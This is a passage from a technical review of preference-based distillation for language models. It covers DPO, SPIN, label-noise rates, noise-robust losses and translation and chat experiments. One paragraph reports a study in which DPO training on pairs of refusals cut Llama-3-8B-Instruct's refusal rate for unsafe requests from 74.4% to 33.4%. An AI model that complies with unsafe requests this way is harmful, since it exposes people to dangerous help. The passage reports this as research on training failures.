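These results assume that the student can represent any distribution, that both models that write the answers give every possible answer some probability, and that training uses unlimited pairs and continues until the loss can't fall any further. Kim and colleagues note that limited capacity and imperfect optimisation often keep real models from reaching the optimum.

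One reason is the size of the numbers. If each token in a 300-token answer has a log-probability that is on average 0.2 higher under the teacher than under the student, the log-ratio for the whole answer is 60. With $\beta = 0.1$, its ideal score would contribute 600 to the student's log-odds. DPO's updates become very small long before that. Once the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers has widened by 50, the weight on the pair's update has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007. SODA also makes only one pass over the pairs.

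In the example, the labels favoured A in 60% of the mixed pairs and B in the rest, and this disagreement kept the student's odds finite. In a real dataset, long answers almost never recur, so each pair of texts appears in one order only. The loss on that pair then keeps falling as the gap widens. Conflicting labels average out only to the extent that the student treats similar texts alike. Short training and small learning rates probably do much to keep the student within reasonable bounds.

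Under ideal conditions, SeqKD would also match the teacher perfectly. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) points out that the ideal result of plain fine-tuning is exactly the distribution that produced the training answers, but that reaching it takes a great many good samples. So at $\beta = 1$ and without a warm-up, source-labelled pairs have the same ideal result as imitation, and the density-ratio result can't by itself explain why PLaD beat SeqKD. The explanation must involve limited capacity, limited data, or some benefit from overshooting the teacher.

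The result doesn't carry over directly to PLaD anyway, because PLaD's hinge loss has no reference model. In the two-answer example, let $d$ be the student's log-odds of A over B. With a margin of 1, the average hinge loss over the mixed pairs is

$$0.6\,\max(0,\,1-d) + 0.4\,\max(0,\,1+d).$$

This falls until $d = 1$ and rises afterwards, so the ideal student writes A 73% of the time, whether the teacher writes A 51% or 99% of the time. With only two answers, the student learns from the hinge loss which one the teacher favours relative to the student, and the margin sets the odds, whereas from DPO's loss it learns how strongly the teacher favours that answer. A warm-up doesn't change the end point either, but it changes where training begins and therefore where a short run stops.

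Won and colleagues compared DPO with a hinge loss and several other losses on small artificial distributions, and DPO came closest to the target. They had built the data to meet the conditions of their theorem about DPO, so the result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that DPO produces better students on real text.

### Self-play and the point where training stops

The mismatch between the reference model and the source of the rejected answers disappears when one model serves as both. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024, a different group from SODA's) proposes such a method, called SPIN. In each round, the current model answers the prompts in an existing fine-tuning dataset. Its answers become the rejected halves of the pairs, and the dataset's answers are the chosen halves. The current model is also the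 reference. After training, the new model replaces it for the next round.

With the logistic loss, their theorem for a single round is

$$p_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; p_t(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_t(y)}\right)^{1/\lambda},$$

where $p_t$ is the model at round $t$, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the chosen answers and $\lambda$ plays the part of DPO's $\beta$. It is the density-ratio result with $p_R = \pi_{\text{ref}} = p_t$. A second theorem covers a wider family of losses, including hinge losses applied to the same log-ratios. If the model already matches the data, no further change can lower the loss. If it doesn't match, there is some $\lambda$ for which a change can. The reason is intuitive: once the chosen and rejected answers come from the same distribution, no classifier can tell them apart better than chance. The theorem assumes that some setting of the model's weights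 reproduces the data exactly, which a small student of a large teacher may not be able to do.

Chen, Deng and colleagues took the chosen answers in their experiments from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, although they describe these answers as human. The experiments were therefore in effect distillation with source labels, which makes them more relevant here than the paper's title suggests.

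The theorem identifies where training can stop but doesn't guarantee that training gets there. If every round reached its exact optimum, each round would multiply the student's distance from the target, in log-odds, by $1 - 1/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, one round is enough. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the multiplier is −9, so in the two-answer example the student would go from 50% A to 98% in the first round and to practically zero in the second. Training with exact rounds converges only if $\lambda$ is above one half.

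Chen, Deng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 in all but the last round and saw no such swings. Their 7-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and finally 63.16, which suggests that each round stopped well before its optimum. They took the shrinking gains to mean that the model was reaching its limit. But they had cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds and raised $\lambda$ to 5.0 for the last one, and either change would make the gains smaller.

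### What wrong labels do to the update

In the density-ratio view, a source label is never wrong, since the teacher really did write the chosen answer. It can only be wrong about quality. The simplest way to see what such errors cost is a linear loss, $-\Delta$, where $\Delta = g(y_c) - g(y_r)$ is the gap inside DPO's sigmoid before multiplying by $\beta$. Each correctly labelled pair moves the student in the direction $\nabla\Delta$ that widens the gap. If a fraction $e$ of the labels, picked at random, are reversed, the average update is

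$$(1-e)\,\nabla\Delta - e\,\nabla\Delta = (1-2e)\,\nabla\Delta.$$

With 10% of labels reversed, the average update is 80% of its full size. With 30% reversed it is 40%, and with 50% it is zero. Below 50%, the average update still points in the right direction, so a student can learn from quite poor labels, but more slowly.

A linear loss is unsuitable for long training because it has no minimum and can push the rejected answers' log-probabilities down forever, which is why SPIN uses the logistic loss. For DPO, the factor is exact at the first step, when every pair has the same weight. Later, DPO's extra weight goes increasingly to the mislabelled pairs, because an improving student's rankings contradict their labels. If 10% of otherwise consistent labels are flipped at random, the updates from correct and flipped labels balance when the student's implied confidence in the better answer reaches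 90%.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) corrects for random flips. Its loss takes $(1-e)$ times the DPO loss for the label as given, subtracts $e$ times the loss for the reversed label, and divides the result by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the flip rate. On average this equals the loss on clean labels. The correction adds variance, so the paper's bound on the error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)$, and the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows by $1/(1-2e)^2$. At a flip rate of 40%, that is 25 times as many pairs. The paper tested this rate on 10,000 pairs of film reviews, with the aim of training a model to write positive ones. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.99 on clean labels and 0.88 on the flipped ones, while the corrected loss reached 0.99 on the flipped ones.

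The factor is consistent with PLaD's larger gains on summaries than on dialogue. If the reward model's judgments are correct, the teacher-student win rates give factors of 0.30 on summaries and 0.08 on dialogue for LLaMA-2, and 0.22 and 0.10 for GPT-Neo. Within each model family, the students' gains are roughly proportional to these factors, but with only two tasks per family, this could easily be a coincidence.

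The factor is unreliable for source labels in general, because their errors aren't random flips. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, every kind of prompt gets 60% of the proper update. But if the student is better than the teacher at one kind of prompt, which makes up 20% of the data, and worse at all the others, the average is still 60%, while the update on that one kind has full strength in the wrong direction. More data won't fix this, because new prompts of that kind will have the same error. Nor will Chowdhury and colleagues' correction, which assumes the same flip rate everywhere. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in *SODA* that their labels would become noisier with students of around 72 billion parameters or more, whose answers begin to compete with the teacher's.

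### When the chosen answer also becomes less likely

The results so far concern the odds between the chosen and rejected answers, which can improve while both answers become less likely. Suppose a student starts with 40% on the chosen answer, 40% on the rejected one and 20% on a third, and finishes with 30%, 5% and 65%. The loss has fallen because the chosen answer is now six times as likely as the rejected one, but the probability both answers lost has gone to the third, which was not marked as preferred in any label.

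*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this likelihood displacement and defined it as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while training reduces the loss. Overshooting can cause it even under ideal conditions. In the two-answer example with $\beta = 0.1$, 40% of the teacher's answers are B, but the student's probability of writing B drops from 50% to under 2%. The average log-probability of the teacher's answers falls from −0.69 to −1.64, even though the student has minimized the loss exactly.

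Razin and colleagues showed that the preferred answer can also lose probability to one with the opposite meaning, which is far less benign. They trained small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They explain that the update moves the model's internal state along the difference between the two words' output vectors. "No" and "Never" have a lot in common, and the common part cancels, so the difference may have little to do with "No" and can point towards "Yes".

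For longer answers, a similarity score derived from the model's internal representations of the two texts predicted how training changed the chosen answer's probability. On a public preference dataset, that probability fell most after training on the pairs with the highest scores and rose after training on the pairs with the lowest. The number of edits between the two texts didn't predict these changes.

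Displacement can be serious. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so most of the training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, and probability shifted to compliant answers. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be harmless for general instruction-following, since DPO has worked well there.

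Teacher-student pairs are probably less prone to displacement than pairs of answers from one model, because two models tend to write more distinct answers. Razin and colleagues found no displacement when they used refusal data from a varied set of models, although people had labelled those pairs. They also found that the riskiest pairs often had the longer answer in the rejected position, which should be less common when a wordy teacher always supplies the chosen answer. The risk should grow as the student comes to write like its teacher, so rejected answers saved from before the warm-up may be less likely to cause displacement, even though they cause the overshoot. Displacement could still occur in PLaD, since its hinge loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, and its teacher and student wrote short summaries of the same posts.

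## Measurements of how often the labels are wrong and what the errors do

Random label errors multiply the average training update by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong, so a student can learn far more from pairs with 15% of the labels wrong than from pairs with 45% wrong. Researchers have estimated e by auditing datasets and studied its effects by deliberately reversing labels. Audits usually treat the ranking given by a reward model, an AI judge or a person as correct, but these often disagree with one another.

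### Source labels checked against other models

The reward model in *PLaD* preferred the teacher's answer on 54% to 65% of prompts. If the reward model was always right, 35% to 46% of the source labels were wrong. The last column below applies the bound from Chowdhury and colleagues, in which the number of pairs needed grows with 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong.

| Setting | Labels wrong | 1 − 2e | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels |
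|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, TL;DR | 35% | 0.30 | 11 times |
| GPT-Neo, TL;DR | 39% | 0.22 | 21 times |
| GPT-Neo, Anthropic-HH | 45% | 0.10 | 91 times |
| LLaMA-2, Anthropic-HH | 46% | 0.08 | 159 times |

The multiples are only rough, since the bound assumes random errors and a corrected loss. They also depend heavily on the judge when the error rate is near 50%. GPT-3.5-turbo, the second judge in *PLaD*, chose the teacher's response on 59% of dialogue prompts, which would lower the multiple to about 31.

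These figures don't account for the reward model's own mistakes. It matched the human choice on only 71% of held-out summary comparisons and 69% of dialogue ones. If its mistakes don't depend on which model wrote the answer, they pull the measured win rate towards 50%. Correcting the LLaMA-2 figures for this suggests that a person would prefer the teacher's answer on about 85% of summaries and 60% of dialogues, so the noise rates would be 15% and 40%. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because a reward model tends to be more accurate when one answer is clearly better, and it may score some of the teacher's habits more highly than people would.

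A noise rate also counts every error equally. Suppose that on 80% of the dialogue prompts the two answers are about equally good and the reward model's choice is close to random. On the other 20%, the teacher's answer is clearly better 70% of the time and the student's is clearly better 30% of the time. The teacher's win rate would be 54%, as in *PLaD*, but only 6% of the labels would be badly wrong. Near-ties occur in public datasets. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 graded, has a pair of almost identical answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois. Both have a score of 8.5, but one is still labeled "chosen".

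One audit that counted ties is *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from Argilla, which makes data-labelling software. It audited Intel's *orca_dpo_pairs*, a public dataset of 12,859 pairs in which the chosen answer always came from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. GPT-4 Turbo rated both answers in every pair, in shuffled order. It rated the rejected answer higher in about 2,000 pairs (16%) and the chosen answer higher in about 53%. About 4,000 pairs (31%) had no winner, including any that it failed to rate. Without the ties, 23% of the source labels were wrong. If half the ties count as wrong, the rate is 31% and the factor is 0.38.

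GPT-4 Turbo, which judged the pairs, belongs to the same family as the models that wrote the chosen answers. If it favours their style, a neutral judge would have reversed more pairs. Argilla reports that a model trained on 5,922 of the cleaned pairs did better than one trained on the whole original set. But the cleaning also dropped ties, low-scoring answers and questions that overlapped with a maths benchmark, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the corrected labels.

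The share of wrong labels varies a lot between datasets. In a later dataset that ranked answers by model size, the ranking matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of pairs.

### How often people agree

Human labels are also noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with one another on 73% of summary comparisons and with their hired labellers on 77%. Bai and colleagues found even lower agreement on dialogue, at 63%.

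Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected published noise rates of 19% to 37% for human labels, 15% to 41% for AI judges and 21% to 37% for reward models. (These are not the Gao and colleagues who reused PLaD's loss.) The human figures come from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and are the rates at which two raters disagreed, 19% without ties and 37% with them. Disagreement rates overstate how often a rater is wrong. If every question has a right answer and raters err independently, two raters who are each wrong 11% of the time will disagree on about 19% of pairs.

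Disagreement between labellers also limits how accurate any other label can look. Suppose two labellers agree on 73% of pairs. The best possible reward model, which always picks the answer that most people prefer, would match a randomly chosen labeller on at most 84% of pairs, and on as few as 73% if people split evenly on some pairs and agree completely on the rest. PLaD's reward model, at 71% on summaries, may therefore have been closer to the best possible accuracy than it seems.

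Some disagreement between labels is error. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives distracted annotators and malicious changes to the data as examples. But people also want different things. One reader may want a summary of a Reddit post to include the poster's question, while another wants it short. If 60% of readers prefer one summary and 40% the other, the minority hasn't made a mistake. The Bradley–Terry model represents this split as a small difference in score, and with enough such labels DPO learns a mild preference. Replacing every label with the majority's choice would make the data look cleaner but teach the student a stronger preference than people have.

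In simulations by Gao and colleagues, one artificial labeller chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and a temperature setting makes it more or less erratic. At a temperature of 1, it follows the probabilities exactly. Their published settings imply that about 21% of its labels on summaries and 29% on dialogue would then favour the lower-scoring response. The usual definition counts those labels as noise, although the labeller behaves just as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

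No one can tell from a single label whether it is an error or a minority view. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) quantifies this for a pair on which people would split 60:40 and whose label is as likely to be reversed as not. Even a method with access to the true scores will be wrong 40% of the time about whether someone reversed the label.

### Experiments that reverse labels on purpose

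Gao and colleagues trained a large "gold" reward model on human comparisons and treated its scores as correct, which avoided disputes over the true labels. A small T5 model, already fine-tuned for summarisation or dialogue, wrote eight answers to each prompt, which they grouped into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the gold model, added a controlled amount of noise to the labels, and trained the T5 model on them with DPO. The gold model then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model, so a win rate of 50% meant that training had produced no improvement.

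Each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped at 45% noise, but at 50% it made the model slightly worse.

The shape of this curve is consistent with how much data noisy labels require. By the formula used for PLaD, a developer needs about 6 times as many pairs at 30% noise as with noise-free labels, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%. At 50%, no number is enough. With a fixed dataset, performance should therefore fall slowly at first and then sharply as noise increases. Judging by its reward model, PLaD's dialogue labels were on the steep part of the curve, where a small change in the noise rate has a large effect on performance.

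Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of noise. In one, every label had the same chance of being wrong. The other two came from the erratic Bradley–Terry labeller and a labeller that used the gold scores plus random error, both of which make most of their mistakes on close pairs. At the same noise rate, all three kinds did about the same harm. This is a little surprising, because mistakes on close pairs should do less harm. But a labeller that is wrong 40% of the time must also get many clear pairs wrong, and at low noise rates the losses may be too small to tell apart. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also concentrates its artificial errors on close pairs, and describes this as more realistic than uniform noise.

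Tying the model more tightly to its starting point generally didn't help. Discarding pairs with a small difference in gold score helped when the errors fell mostly on close pairs. With a good threshold, the model improved even though the filter removed more than half the data. The filter didn't help when the noise was uniform. It also has little practical use, since a developer who had the gold reward model could relabel the pairs.

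Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, found much milder effects. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 20,000 Anthropic-HH pairs. Its win rate was 84.5% with the original labels, 81.8% with 20% of them reversed, and 79.6% with 40% reversed. The two experiments differ in at least three ways that could explain this:

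- Nishimori and colleagues compared the model's answers with reference answers from the dataset, which a modern Llama model may often beat before any preference training. Even useless labels might then leave a high win rate, so a loss of 4.9 points could be a large part of what DPO had gained.
- They reversed labels that were already noisy. If 25% of the original labels were wrong, reversing 40% at random would raise the noise rate from 25% to 45%, and the run with "no noise" would already have lost half its signal. Gao and colleagues started from labels that were correct by definition.
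- Their judge was GPT-4o-mini, which may not value what the Anthropic annotators valued. Gao and colleagues used the same reward model to set the labels and to grade the results, which makes any damage to the labels easier to see.

Two more experiments suggest that the mild result isn't typical. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reversed 40% of the labels in TL;DR, and the win rate of a DPO-trained Llama-2-7B against the dataset's preferred summaries fell from 56.8% to 35.2%. On UltraFeedback, the same model lost 6.5 points. Luo and colleagues measured the loss most directly, by comparing models trained on partly reversed labels with a model trained on the original ones. The models trained on partly reversed labels won 45.9% of comparisons with 10% of labels reversed, 41.7% with 20%, and 34.5% with 30%.

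### Losses designed for noisy labels

DPO gives the most weight to labels that the student contradicts, so wrong labels gain influence as the student improves. Several methods change this weight, which in DPO lies between 0 and 1.

Label smoothing mixes a small share ε of the loss for the reversed label into the ordinary loss, which subtracts ε from the weight. With ε at 0.1, the loss stops raising the student's implied confidence in a label once it reaches 90%. rDPO, the correction by Chowdhury and colleagues, instead adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight. At a flip rate of 40% it adds 2, which makes every update much stronger, including those from wrong labels. The correction still works on average because most labels are right.

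Unlike DPO, the sigmoid loss, which Nishimori and colleagues tested, gives little weight to labels that the student strongly contradicts. If $z$ is the student's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, DPO's weight is $\sigma(-z)$ and the sigmoid loss's weight is $\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$. At $z = -4$, DPO gives a weight of 0.98 and the sigmoid loss 0.02. Nearly ignoring these labels is a good idea only if the student's confidence that they are wrong is justified.

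ROPO, a method meant to protect against bad labels, combines the DPO loss with a sigmoid loss. Partway through training, it drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. To replace them, it samples new answers from the student and marks them as rejected in favour of one of the original answers, though this also produces source labels.

The table shows win rates from three papers. The opponents differ, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

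| Experiment | Labels reversed | DPO, original labels | DPO, reversed labels | Label smoothing | rDPO | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues, Anthropic-HH | 40% | 84.5 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | 82.1 (sigmoid) |
| Nishimori and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 40% | 60.3 | 55.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 60.7 (sigmoid) |
| Liang and colleagues, UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | 40% | 90.6 | 82.7 | 58.9 | 83.2 | 87.7 (ROPO) |
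| Liang and colleagues, TL;DR, Llama-2-7B | 40% | 56.8 | 35.2 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 79.2 (ROPO) |
| Luo and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 30% | 50.0 | 34.5 | 29.9 | 40.0 | 55.1 (RW-DPO) |

Label smoothing usually did no better than DPO, and on one dataset it did far worse. rDPO recovered at most half of the lost win rate, and in one experiment it scored slightly below DPO, even though Luo and colleagues and Nishimori and colleagues supplied the true flip rate, which a developer wouldn't know. rDPO has done better in tests by its inventors, Chowdhury and colleagues. Besides their test on film reviews, they trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's data without reversing any labels and assumed that 10% were wrong. The win rate improved by 51% over the starting model with rDPO, 46% with DPO and 39% with label smoothing.

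The newer methods recovered much more, but probably not just by repairing the reversed labels. On TL;DR with Llama-2-7B, ROPO beat DPO by 22 points even when no labels had been reversed. Liang and colleagues take such leads as evidence that the original dataset was already noisy. That may be partly right, but ROPO also trains on new answers from the student, which could help on clean data too. They also call filtering the most effective component, but the sigmoid term added more in their test of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels reversed. The sigmoid term raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, filtering then raised it to 88.1%, and adding the new pairs lowered it slightly to 87.7%.

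RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues' method, estimates a reliability weight for each pair during training and gives less weight to labels that the student contradicts. It flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others, yet its students beat the DPO model trained on the original labels. Another method, PLC-DPO, did about as well, although its corrections were no more likely than random ones to fall on reversed labels. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been reversed, so at least some of the benefit seems to come from something other than finding the wrong labels.

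### Why random flips are a poor model of source-label errors

In most of these experiments, every label was equally likely to be wrong, and in the rest, labels on close pairs were more likely to be wrong. Errors in source labels instead cluster on the kinds of prompt that the student handles better than the teacher. If the student writes better Welsh than the teacher and 5% of the prompts are in Welsh, the Welsh labels could all be wrong while the overall noise rate is only 5%. An overall win rate after training could also hide the problem completely.

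A different loss won't fix the problem, because the loss depends only on the two texts and their order. Source labels always rank the teacher's answer first, so the training data would be identical whether that answer is better or worse. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who always favours GPT-4 over an older model as an example of one-sided noise, and they prove that one-sided noise is equivalent to random noise for their purposes. But their noise model requires labels to be right more than half the time whichever answer is better, and this annotator is wrong every time the older model's answer is better.

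Filtering by loss has a similar weakness. ROPO drops the pairs on which the student's loss is highest. When labels are flipped at random, many of those are reversed pairs that go against a pattern in the rest of the data. With source labels, the pattern is whatever separates the teacher's writing from the student's, so the filter would tend to drop teacher answers that don't sound like the teacher, and it would keep a bad answer written in the teacher's usual style.

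A more realistic experiment would reverse all the labels on one kind of prompt, such as coding questions, and test the student on that kind separately. The closest test in these papers is a simulation by Luo and colleagues, in which a simple linear model learned from artificial comparisons. In one version, the errors depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. They measured the angle between the preference each method learned and the true one. With correct labels, the angle was 0.153. With the errors, it averaged 0.591 for DPO and 0.566 for RW-DPO, the best method they tried, across noise rates from 10% to 40%.

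## Experiments in which a reward model or AI judge ranks the answers

Source labels identify which model wrote each answer but carry no information about the answer's quality. A reward model or AI judge compares the answers themselves, so it can rank the student's answer above the teacher's on prompts where the student's is better. But it also makes mistakes, and the student learns from them.

PLaD's reordering experiment isolated the scorer's effect, but few other studies do. Most change two or more of the answers, the loss and the scorer at once, so their headline gains can't be attributed to the scorer alone.

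### Translations ranked by quality-estimation models

Translation suits this approach because researchers had already trained models to rate translations. A quality-estimation model scores a translation against the source sentence, without a correct translation for comparison. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) used two such models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, to build training pairs for ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model based on LLaMA-2.

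Xu and colleagues took about 2,000 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in many languages, and covered translation in both directions between English and five other languages. Each sentence had three translations, one each from GPT-4, ALMA and a human. They averaged the scores that the two evaluation models gave each translation, marked the best translation as chosen and the worst as rejected, and discarded the third. GPT-4 was in effect the teacher and ALMA the student, but either model's translation could be marked as chosen.

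The metrics often scored the models' translations above the human reference. For translation into English, KIWI-XXL preferred ALMA's version to the reference 73% of the time and GPT-4's version 79% of the time. For XCOMET, the figures were 60% and 54%, respectively. For translation out of English, the models' versions scored higher than the reference in 35% to 49% of cases.

Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that human references are often flawed. For translation into English, there is another explanation. Professional translators put the FLORES-200 sentences into other languages from English sources, so the English "reference" is the original sentence, and the models were translating a translation. In the paper's example, the reference is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", where CEP is Haiti's electoral council. Xu and colleagues fault it for not giving the council's full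 name. The Chinese text says that Martelly was selected for the council for the fifth time, and both models wrote something similar. But Martelly was Haiti's president, and the original means that this was the fifth council of his presidency. A scorer given only the Chinese text may well rate the reference below the models' translations, even though only the reference is true.

To train on the pairs, Xu and colleagues dropped DPO's reference model, which halves the memory cost, and added the ordinary imitation loss on the chosen translation:

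$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_c \mid x)\big]$$

The table gives average scores over the five languages.

| Model | Out of English, KIWI-XXL | Out of English, XCOMET | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA before training | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
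| Fine-tuned on chosen translations only | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| DPO plus the imitation loss | 84.74 | 93.53 | 82.42 | 89.05 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |

CPO put ALMA above GPT-4 for translation out of English and close behind it for translation into English. Training on the same preference pairs with plain DPO made ALMA slightly worse, but adding the imitation loss to DPO produced most of CPO's gain. This may be because plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen translations along with the rejected ones, which the imitation loss prevents, but Xu and colleagues didn't measure this. For translation into English, imitating the chosen translations alone produced 70% of the XCOMET gain, so part of the scorers' contribution there was to pick good text.

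None of these runs always chose GPT-4's translation over ALMA's, so we can't tell from the experiment whether ranking by score works better than ranking by which model wrote the translation. The two rules would probably have disagreed often. Xu and colleagues break down the translations in their pairs by source, and the breakdown seems to refer to the chosen ones. If so, ALMA supplied 31% to 46% of them, depending on the language.

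Xu and colleagues also had about 2,100 pairs ranked by people, each with one translation from Google Translate and one from GPT-4. The annotators called 23% of the pairs ties, and GPT-4 won 52% of the rest. Adding these human labels to the training data hardly changed the average scores. Xu and colleagues suggest that the ties and human bias were the reason, and mention cases where they disagreed with the annotators. But the human labels made up less than a tenth of the data and covered only two of the ten translation directions. The scorers that ranked the other pairs also graded the trained model, so human labels that contradicted the scorers' rankings were unlikely to raise its scores.

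### GPT-4 as the judge

Zephyr, a chat model that Tunstall and colleagues released in 2023, made judge labels popular for chat. Gao and colleagues, in the paper that reused PLaD's loss, describe the method as collecting answers from several models, having GPT-4 rank them, and training on the ranked answers with DPO. The student need not have written either answer in a pair, so it learns GPT-4's opinion of other models' writing, which may have little to do with the student's own mistakes.

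*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) again included the student's answers in the pairs. It compared always preferring the teacher's answer with letting a judge rank the teacher's and student's answers. A judge should become more useful as the student improves, because the teacher's answer is then less reliably the better one. The method, whose name comes from game theory, aims for a model that wins at least half its comparisons against any rival. Unlike Bradley–Terry, it doesn't assume that each answer has a hidden score.

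Researchers still use this approach, although GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) studies Direct Nash Optimization empirically, and work on delta learning and the Olmo 3 models has included relabelling with GPT-4o. Other researchers have tried to get more information from the scorer than which answer is better.

### Graded preferences in place of win or lose

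A standard preference label records which answer won but not by how much, so DPO treats an answer that wins because of an extra detail the same as one that wins because its rival is dangerous. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method called PAD that preserves the size of the difference. The student writes four answers to each prompt, and the teacher only scores them. The score combines the average log-probability per token that the teacher gives an answer (20% of the weight) with the log-probability that the teacher picks it when all four appear as options in a multiple-choice question (80%).

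PAD then converts the scores into a probability for each of the 24 possible rankings of four answers, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model for more than two answers. It also computes ranking probabilities from the student's log-probabilities, and trains the student to bring these closer to the teacher's. With two answers, PAD would multiply the gap between their scores by 10 and apply the sigmoid. A gap of 0.02 would become a 55% preference and a gap of 0.5 a preference of over 99%, whereas DPO would mark one answer as chosen in both cases.

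Gu and colleagues used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback to distill a 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model into a 2-billion-parameter one, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 3-billion-parameter one. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length and judged by Llama-3.1-70B.

| Method | Gemma student | Llama student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.5 | 27.8 |
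| SeqKD | 42.9 | 29.5 |
| DPO on the best and worst of the student's answers | 43.8 | 31.4 |
| PAD with a single ranking | 46.1 | 32.7 |
| PAD with graded preferences | 49.6 | 33.6 |
| Teacher | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The two PAD rows come closest to isolating the effect of grading, because they use the same scoring procedure and differ only in the form of the label and the loss needed to fit it. On AlpacaEval, grading added 3.5 points for Gemma and 0.9 for Llama, but the benchmark has only 805 questions, so the standard error of such a difference could be as high as 2.5 points. Grading also raised scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, by 0.9 and 1.5 points. Grading therefore seems to help, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

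The teacher generates no answers in PAD, so a student can evidently gain from a teacher's judgement without training on the teacher's answers. But the method needs the teacher's probabilities, so it doesn't work with a black-box teacher.

Two other methods grade the text as the student writes it. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Ko and colleagues, 2025) keeps DPO's pairs and adds a reward from the teacher's value function, which estimates how well a partly written answer will turn out. The reward at each step is the change in that estimate, so the rewards for a whole answer add up to the difference between its final and starting values. This technique, called potential-based shaping, leaves DPO's ideal student unchanged. It may help a small model get closer to that ideal, but it can't correct a wrong label, because the ideal student still prefers the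 wrong answer. Kwon and colleagues report better results than DPO across benchmarks and model sizes. In one example, their student and its teacher gave weight to the same words, including "sunlight" and "chlorophyll".

Gao and colleagues instead score each possible next token by how much DPO had raised its probability in the teacher. With the fullest version of their method, a 1.8-billion-parameter student gained 0.60 points on MT-Bench's ten-point scale, compared with 0.07 from ordinary DPO. A 500-million-parameter student gained 0.21, while DPO lowered its score by 0.02. This suggests that very small models struggle to learn when they are told only which answer is better. However, the fullest version also begins with a round of ordinary distillation, so the gains can't all be attributed to the token scores.

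### Reward models trained on teacher and student answers

In all of these methods, the scores come from a model that existed beforehand. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, built a scorer from the teacher's and student's own answers to maths and multiple-choice questions, without outside labels. (They are a different group from PLaD's.) The procedure has four steps:

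1. The teacher answers each question many times. If one final answer reaches a share of about 70%, it serves as the correct answer.
2. The student fine-tunes on the teacher's solutions that reach this answer, then writes 30 solutions of its own per question.
3. A reward model learns to score the teacher's correct solutions above the student's correct ones, and the student's correct solutions above its incorrect ones.
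4. Reinforcement learning trains the student on the reward model's scores. A solution with the wrong final answer can't earn a positive reward.

When the teacher's and student's solutions are both correct, step 3 labels the pair by source and always prefers the teacher's. Zhang and colleagues justify this by arguing that a student can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

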